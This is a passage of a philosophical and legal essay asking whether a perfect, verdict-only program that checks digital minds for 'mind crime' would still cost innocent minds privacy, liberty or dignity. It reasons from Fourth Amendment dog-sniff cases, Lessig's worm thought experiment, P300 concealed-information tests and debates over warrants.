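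With a fixed list, even frequent checks would reveal little. If a program flagged one check in a million and ran every hour for a year, its 8,760 verdicts would carry less than 0.2 bits in total, on average. The same number of freely chosen yes-or-no questions could reveal up to 8,760 bits. The operators would also have to block other outputs, because a program that released its score, or ran longer on some thoughts than on others, would reveal more than its verdict.

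Shire and Kim's results make it hard to keep a list completely fixed, because a probe needs adjusting when the mind changes, and each adjustment gives the operators a chance to ask something new. One safeguard would be to require the consent of the mind's representative for every change, and to count each change against a limit on the number of different questions the operators may ever ask.

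## What a mind could still lose under a check that never erred

Suppose that the program never makes a mistake and releases only its verdict, and that the list is fair and bans only deliberate and prolonged cruelty to conscious beings inside the mind. The exclusivity and legitimacy premises are then true, and the argument depends on the disclosure premise, that a check harms privacy only through what somebody learns from it. Would an innocent mind lose anything if the program read all of it and nobody learned anything except that it was innocent?

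### A detector, a worm and a brain test

In his *Jacobsen* dissent, Justice Brennan worried about roaming dogs and about a device that could detect cocaine instantly from a distance. *Dog Sniffs, Technology, and the Mythical Constitutional Right to Criminal Privacy* (Melilli, 2014) quotes his warning that police could put the device on a street corner and scan everybody who walked past, or drive it through a neighborhood and identify every home with cocaine inside. Brennan called this an "Orwellian world", and his objection did not depend on the device making mistakes.

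In *Code v2* (2006), the law professor Lawrence Lessig describes a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. The FBI releases it to look for a classified document that is illegal to possess without clearance. The worm scans each computer's entire hard disk. If it finds the document, it notifies the FBI, and if not, it erases itself. It doesn't slow the computer down, and the owner never knows it was there. Lessig considers this better than a dog sniff in one respect, because people who don't know about a search cannot feel anxious about it.

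The third case, the concealed-information test, is a real technique that shows whether somebody recognizes a detail of a crime that only the culprit and the investigators should know. An examiner might show a murder suspect the words "knife", "rope", "hammer", "pistol" and "axe", one at a time and repeatedly, while electrodes on the scalp record brain activity. When people see something rare that is meaningful to them, the recording usually shows a rise in voltage, called the P300, after about 300 milliseconds or more. If the murder weapon was a hammer, that word should produce a larger P300 in the killer than the other words do. An innocent person should react similarly to all five. The examiner is looking for recognition rather than lies, and the suspect doesn't have to say anything.

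With five equally plausible answers, an innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the right one. The chance of doing so on six separate questions is (1/5)⁶, or one in 15,625. Real results are less clear-cut. In 1991, the psychologists Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin tested 20 people on a mock spying mission they had carried out and on another they knew nothing about. The test was right in 87.5 percent of the 40 cases and undecided in the rest. But people can learn to beat it. In a 2004 experiment by Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues, one version of the test detected 82 percent of the "guilty" participants, but only 18 percent of those who had learned to respond secretly to the irrelevant items, for example by wiggling a toe.

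Outside the laboratory, a killer may not remember the crime detail used in the test, and an innocent person may have read about it in a newspaper. Recognizing a murder weapon is not a crime, so even a perfect test would reveal a witness's lawful knowledge to police. The thought experiment works only if nobody but the killer can know the answer.

Brennan's device looks for an object in a pocket or a house, and Lessig's worm reads everything on a disk. The brain test involves a mind, but it records only how that mind reacts to a few words. A program that inspected a digital mind would read thoughts, with the same access to everything that the worm has.

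### The case that nothing private is lost

Loewy (1983), in *The Fourth Amendment as a Device for Protecting the Innocent*, argues that the Fourth Amendment gives nobody a right to hide evidence of a crime, and that it protects guilty people only because police cannot tell in advance who is innocent. Slobogin (2025), in *New and Newer Ways of Thinking About the Fourth Amendment*, quotes Loewy calling a guilty person "an incidental beneficiary" of a rule designed for somebody else.

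Melilli uses this idea to defend dog sniffs, even of homes. He imagines two people who each keep letters in a shoebox in the bedroom closet. One has love letters, and the other has letters planning a bank robbery. Even if police knew what was in both boxes, a judge would issue a warrant only for the robbery letters. Melilli concludes that the robber's secrecy has no value of its own. He argues by analogy that nobody would say citizens had a right to vote if the state could stop them as soon as it had probable cause to think they were about to vote.

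On this view, probable cause exists to limit how many innocent people the police search, so a check that cannot expose an innocent person's affairs does not need it. Melilli suspects some people resist this conclusion because they have doubts about drug laws, so he asks them to imagine a device that detects only the sexual abuse of children. Mind crime, which also has victims, is a similar case.

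These arguments are strong against guilty minds but apply much less to innocent ones. A program that looked for robbery plans in every shoebox would also have to read the love letters. Melilli answers that a dog can convey nothing about lawful things. Dorf (2005), in *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs*, makes the same point by joking that a dog may notice a person's poor hygiene but has the good manners not to tell its handler. Both writers rely, without arguing for it, on the disclosure premise that information does no harm if it never reaches a person.

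There is also a practical argument for narrow checks that does not need the premise. Simmons points out that if an officer already has grounds to search a car, everyone is better off if a dog sniffs the outside than if the officer goes through the trunk. Slobogin cites a court's finding that of 4 million people stopped by New York police between 2004 and 2012, only 1.8 percent had contraband or weapons. With a perfect detector, officers looking only for such things could have left more than 3.9 million people alone.

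Without a narrow check, a government that feared mind crime might demand to read entire minds. In that case, the check would protect a great deal of privacy. But it does so only if it replaces a broader inspection. Police with a perfect detector would probably use it on many people they would never otherwise have stopped, and those people would gain nothing from it.

### Whether a mind is like a home

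If a blindfolded stranger walked through every room of a house while the owner was out, touched nothing and left, the owner would have a complaint, even though the stranger had learned nothing. Someone who values a home as a place of repose could object in the same way to a program that goes through a mind.

The complaint is a good one, but it is about the owner's control of the house, which the stranger violated by entering without permission. It is not about privacy, if privacy means control over who learns what. For a mind, the closest human equivalent is probably bodily integrity, because the program enters the mind itself and not something the mind owns. The best reply is that people object to intruders because of what intruders see, take or break. Radio signals pass through people's bedrooms without making them feel invaded. This reply is fairly convincing for a program that only reads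 the mind, but not for one that alters the mind's activity to read it.

The loss also depends on what does the reading. A simple program is not aware of anything, so it cannot cause the disruptive joint thinking that Wallace-Wolf describes. But Bostrom and Shulman's imagined inspector is itself a digital mind. Until it deletes its memory of what it saw, somebody knows the innocent mind's thoughts, and even a person who accepts the disclosure premise should count that as a loss of privacy.

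A driver who doesn't want police dogs near something private can leave it at home, but a digital mind has nowhere else to put its thoughts. Even its thoughts about the inspection have to form in the memory that the inspecting program is reading. A dog sniff also takes only minutes, while a program could check a mind at every step for as long as the mind existed. In these respects a mind is much more like a home than a car, and it needs more protection than a home does, since a person can leave the house.

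The best argument for comparing minds to cars is that the law regulates cars because they can kill people, and a mind that can create victims inside itself is dangerous in a way that an ordinary bedroom is not. But danger can justify an intrusion without making it any less of one. The comparison with homes does not refute the disclosure premise either, because someone could agree that a mind is the most private place there is and still believe that a check takes nothing from it if nobody learns what is inside.

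### Dignity and being singled out

Lessig suggests that the worm might offend people's dignity even though it doesn't burden them, because the government has searched their papers without any reason to suspect them and treated their disks as places it may enter whenever it likes. An innocent mind could likewise complain that inspectors had treated it as a suspect.

Colb (1996), in *Innocence, Privacy, and Targeting in Fourth Amendment Jurisprudence*, offers a way to separate this complaint from privacy. In her view, guilty people forfeit the privacy they use to hide their crimes but keep the rest. As Slobogin explains, she also recognizes a "targeting" harm, which people suffer, whether guilty or innocent, when officials single them out arbitrarily. If police stop a smuggler because of his race, they wrong him even though he loses no privacy that he deserved to keep.

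Colb thinks that regular, even-handed checkpoints cause no targeting harm, and this gives defenders of narrow checks their best reply. Running a program on every digital mind would single out none of them, much as airport screening singles out no passenger. If operators ran it only on minds that had criticized them, those minds would have a serious complaint, however accurate the program was. Digital minds might also object that governments were checking all of them and no humans. Governments could answer that humans don't create a victim by imagining one, but they would need a similar reason for every item on the list.

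So a universal check can avoid this harm, and a selective one needs a good reason for each choice. In both cases the mind's complaint is about respect and equal treatment, as it would be if officials had singled it out for a tax audit.

### Thinking under observation

A talk published by the University of Oxford quotes the historian John Bagnall Bury as saying that people can think whatever they like as long as they conceal it. A mind under constant inspection might stop feeling that freedom. Wallace-Wolf argues that punishment and other consequences can distort or stop a person's thinking.

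McCarthy-Jones considers second thoughts, in which people ask whether an impulse fits their own values and goals, essential to autonomy. These may be especially vulnerable, because a mind that feared being flagged might push an ugly thought away before examining it. It might also give up on a novel about a torturer in case the character's victims became too lifelike. Nobody would then get to read the novel, even though no inspector had learned anything about it.

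This is a real loss, but mainly a loss of liberty. Privacy matters here because it usually protects that liberty, as people think more freely when they believe nobody is watching. A defender of the check could reply that an innocent mind has nothing to fear from a program that never errs, just as a careful driver has no reason to slow down for a perfect speed camera.

But drivers do slow down when they aren't sure of the speed limit. A mind that couldn't tell when an imagined character became conscious might likewise avoid imagining any character that might come close. Operators could reduce this uncertainty by giving each mind its own copy of the program to run in private, so that it could find out where the limit was without reporting itself. The mind would also have to believe that the official check used the same program and that nobody saw more than the verdict.

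Keeping the check secret, as the FBI does with Lessig's worm, would avoid the problem only for minds that had never heard of such checks. Minds that had heard of them would have to wonder whether one was running. Secrecy would also prevent a mind from challenging a check it didn't know about.

The brain test can also take something from the guilty. Wallace-Wolf argues that people have an interest in thinking about what they have done, and that a compelled confession threatens this interest whether it is compelled by a threat of punishment or a mind-reading machine. A killer who faced a perfect brain test would lose the chance to come to terms with the crime before others knew about it. Even Melilli, who denies that anyone has a right to conceal physical evidence, says that people have a right to keep criminal evidence in their thoughts secret. He bases this on the Fifth Amendment, which bars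 the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. The police may take a suspect's blood without violating that rule, and it is unsettled whether brain waves are more like blood or testimony.

The objection is weaker against a check for mind crime, because the program looks for cruelty that is still going on, while the brain test looks for a memory of something that is over. A torturer cannot reasonably ask for time to reflect while the torture continues. But if the operators added memories of past offenses to the list, the program would be extracting confessions.

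### Power over the list

Even if the list is fair, someone still has the power to change it. Lessig considers a second version of his story in which the FBI needs a judge's permission to put the worm on a computer. To make this possible, the government requires every machine to be "worm-ready", so even computers that are never searched must be open to the worm.

An earlier article, *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* (Lessig 1996), explains that people in such a system lose part of their security against the state, which comes from the limits of technology as well as from law. Officers need a warrant to search a house, and they also cannot see through its walls. If every mind had to run on hardware that was ready for inspection, minds would lose the technological protection and depend entirely on the law and the people who apply it.

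Privacy limits which laws a government can enforce, according to a reader's notes on Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. If police cannot see into bedrooms, a ban on what adults do there has little effect. A perfect check would remove this limit for thoughts, since whoever decided what it looks for could enforce any rule about them.

Philosophers in the republican tradition regard a slave with a kind master as unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. A digital mind under a fair list would be in a similar position if its host could rewrite the list at will. Even if the host never abused that power and no privacy had yet been lost, the mind would have lost some liberty and the security of knowing that its privacy would last.

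A new entry on a confidential list might go unnoticed for years, whereas switching off a mind is hard to hide from those who know it. Control of the list therefore matters even though the host already has far greater powers, since it can switch the mind off and could probably read its memory without any official program. Dividing control of the list among several parties is a better reply to the objection than pointing to those powers, because it would make abuse much less likely. But it also concedes the objection, since there would be no need to divide control if a perfect check with a fair list could do no harm.

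### Checks with and without a warrant

Much of this disagreement is about what the Fourth Amendment is for. In an abstract published by Chapman University, the law professor Lawrence Rosenthal argues that two conceptions of the Amendment lead to different results for binary searches. On the libertarian conception, it keeps society free by limiting the government's power to investigate. A libertarian would therefore want to restrict binary searches, because they would give the government an almost unlimited power to examine private spaces. On the pragmatic conception, the Amendment forbids unjustified intrusions, and courts weigh people's liberty against the needs of law enforcement. A pragmatist could accept binary searches even without any suspicion, because they help the police a great deal and are unlikely to threaten innocent people's legitimate liberty.

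History does not settle which conception is right. Lessig points out that in 1791 officers could not search every house without disturbing everyone who lived there, so the framers never had to decide whether they objected to the disturbance or to the power itself. Lessig calls this a "latent ambiguity" and thinks people today have to make the choice themselves. He quotes the legal scholar James Boyle's question, "Is freedom inversely related to the efficiency of the available means of surveillance?"

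The libertarian conception is more persuasive for digital minds than for cars, since police have a limited number of dogs and a driver notices being stopped. Simmons regards the law of seizure as the main remaining limit on binary searches. If a pedestrian had to stand still for a gun detector, officers would need consent or some reason for suspicion. Dorf would similarly treat a dog's sniff of a person as a seizure, because most people would freeze with a large dog's nose almost touching them. But Simmons accepts that a detector that scans people as they walk past, or a program that screens email in transit, seizes nobody.

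This limit also wouldn't apply to a program that read a mind without pausing it. If the program had to pause the mind for one second in every minute, the mind would lose 24 minutes a day, and a court that treated it as a person could reasonably call that a seizure. The operators could then avoid the problem by writing a faster program, so the limit would disappear just as constant checking became practical.

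Warrants would provide a limit that does not depend on speed. A judge would have to find a reason to suspect a particular mind before anyone could inspect it, so operators could not check minds out of habit or dislike. Most innocent minds would never be checked. But the hardware would still have to be ready for inspection, as in Lessig's second story, so minds would still depend on whoever controlled the list.

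Requiring warrants would also leave many victims of mind crime unprotected. Colb observes that the right to privacy from searches ends when the government has evidence of harm, not when the harm begins. This is usually tolerable, because most crimes leave evidence that somebody can find. But a being imprisoned inside another mind cannot call to anyone outside, and the mind that created it may never do anything outwardly suspicious. A judge would therefore rarely have grounds for a warrant, and the abuse could go on indefinitely.

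This is the best reason for checking minds without suspicion, and it applies to few other items that might be listed as contraband. An independent body could approve a program and schedule of checks instead of approving the check of each suspect. Operators could then check, at random times, every mind capable of creating conscious beings, which would be closer to a checkpoint than to a warrant. The authorities could also offer minds a choice similar to a driver's choice to leave private things at home. A mind that wanted to be left alone could agree to run on hardware too small to hold another conscious being.
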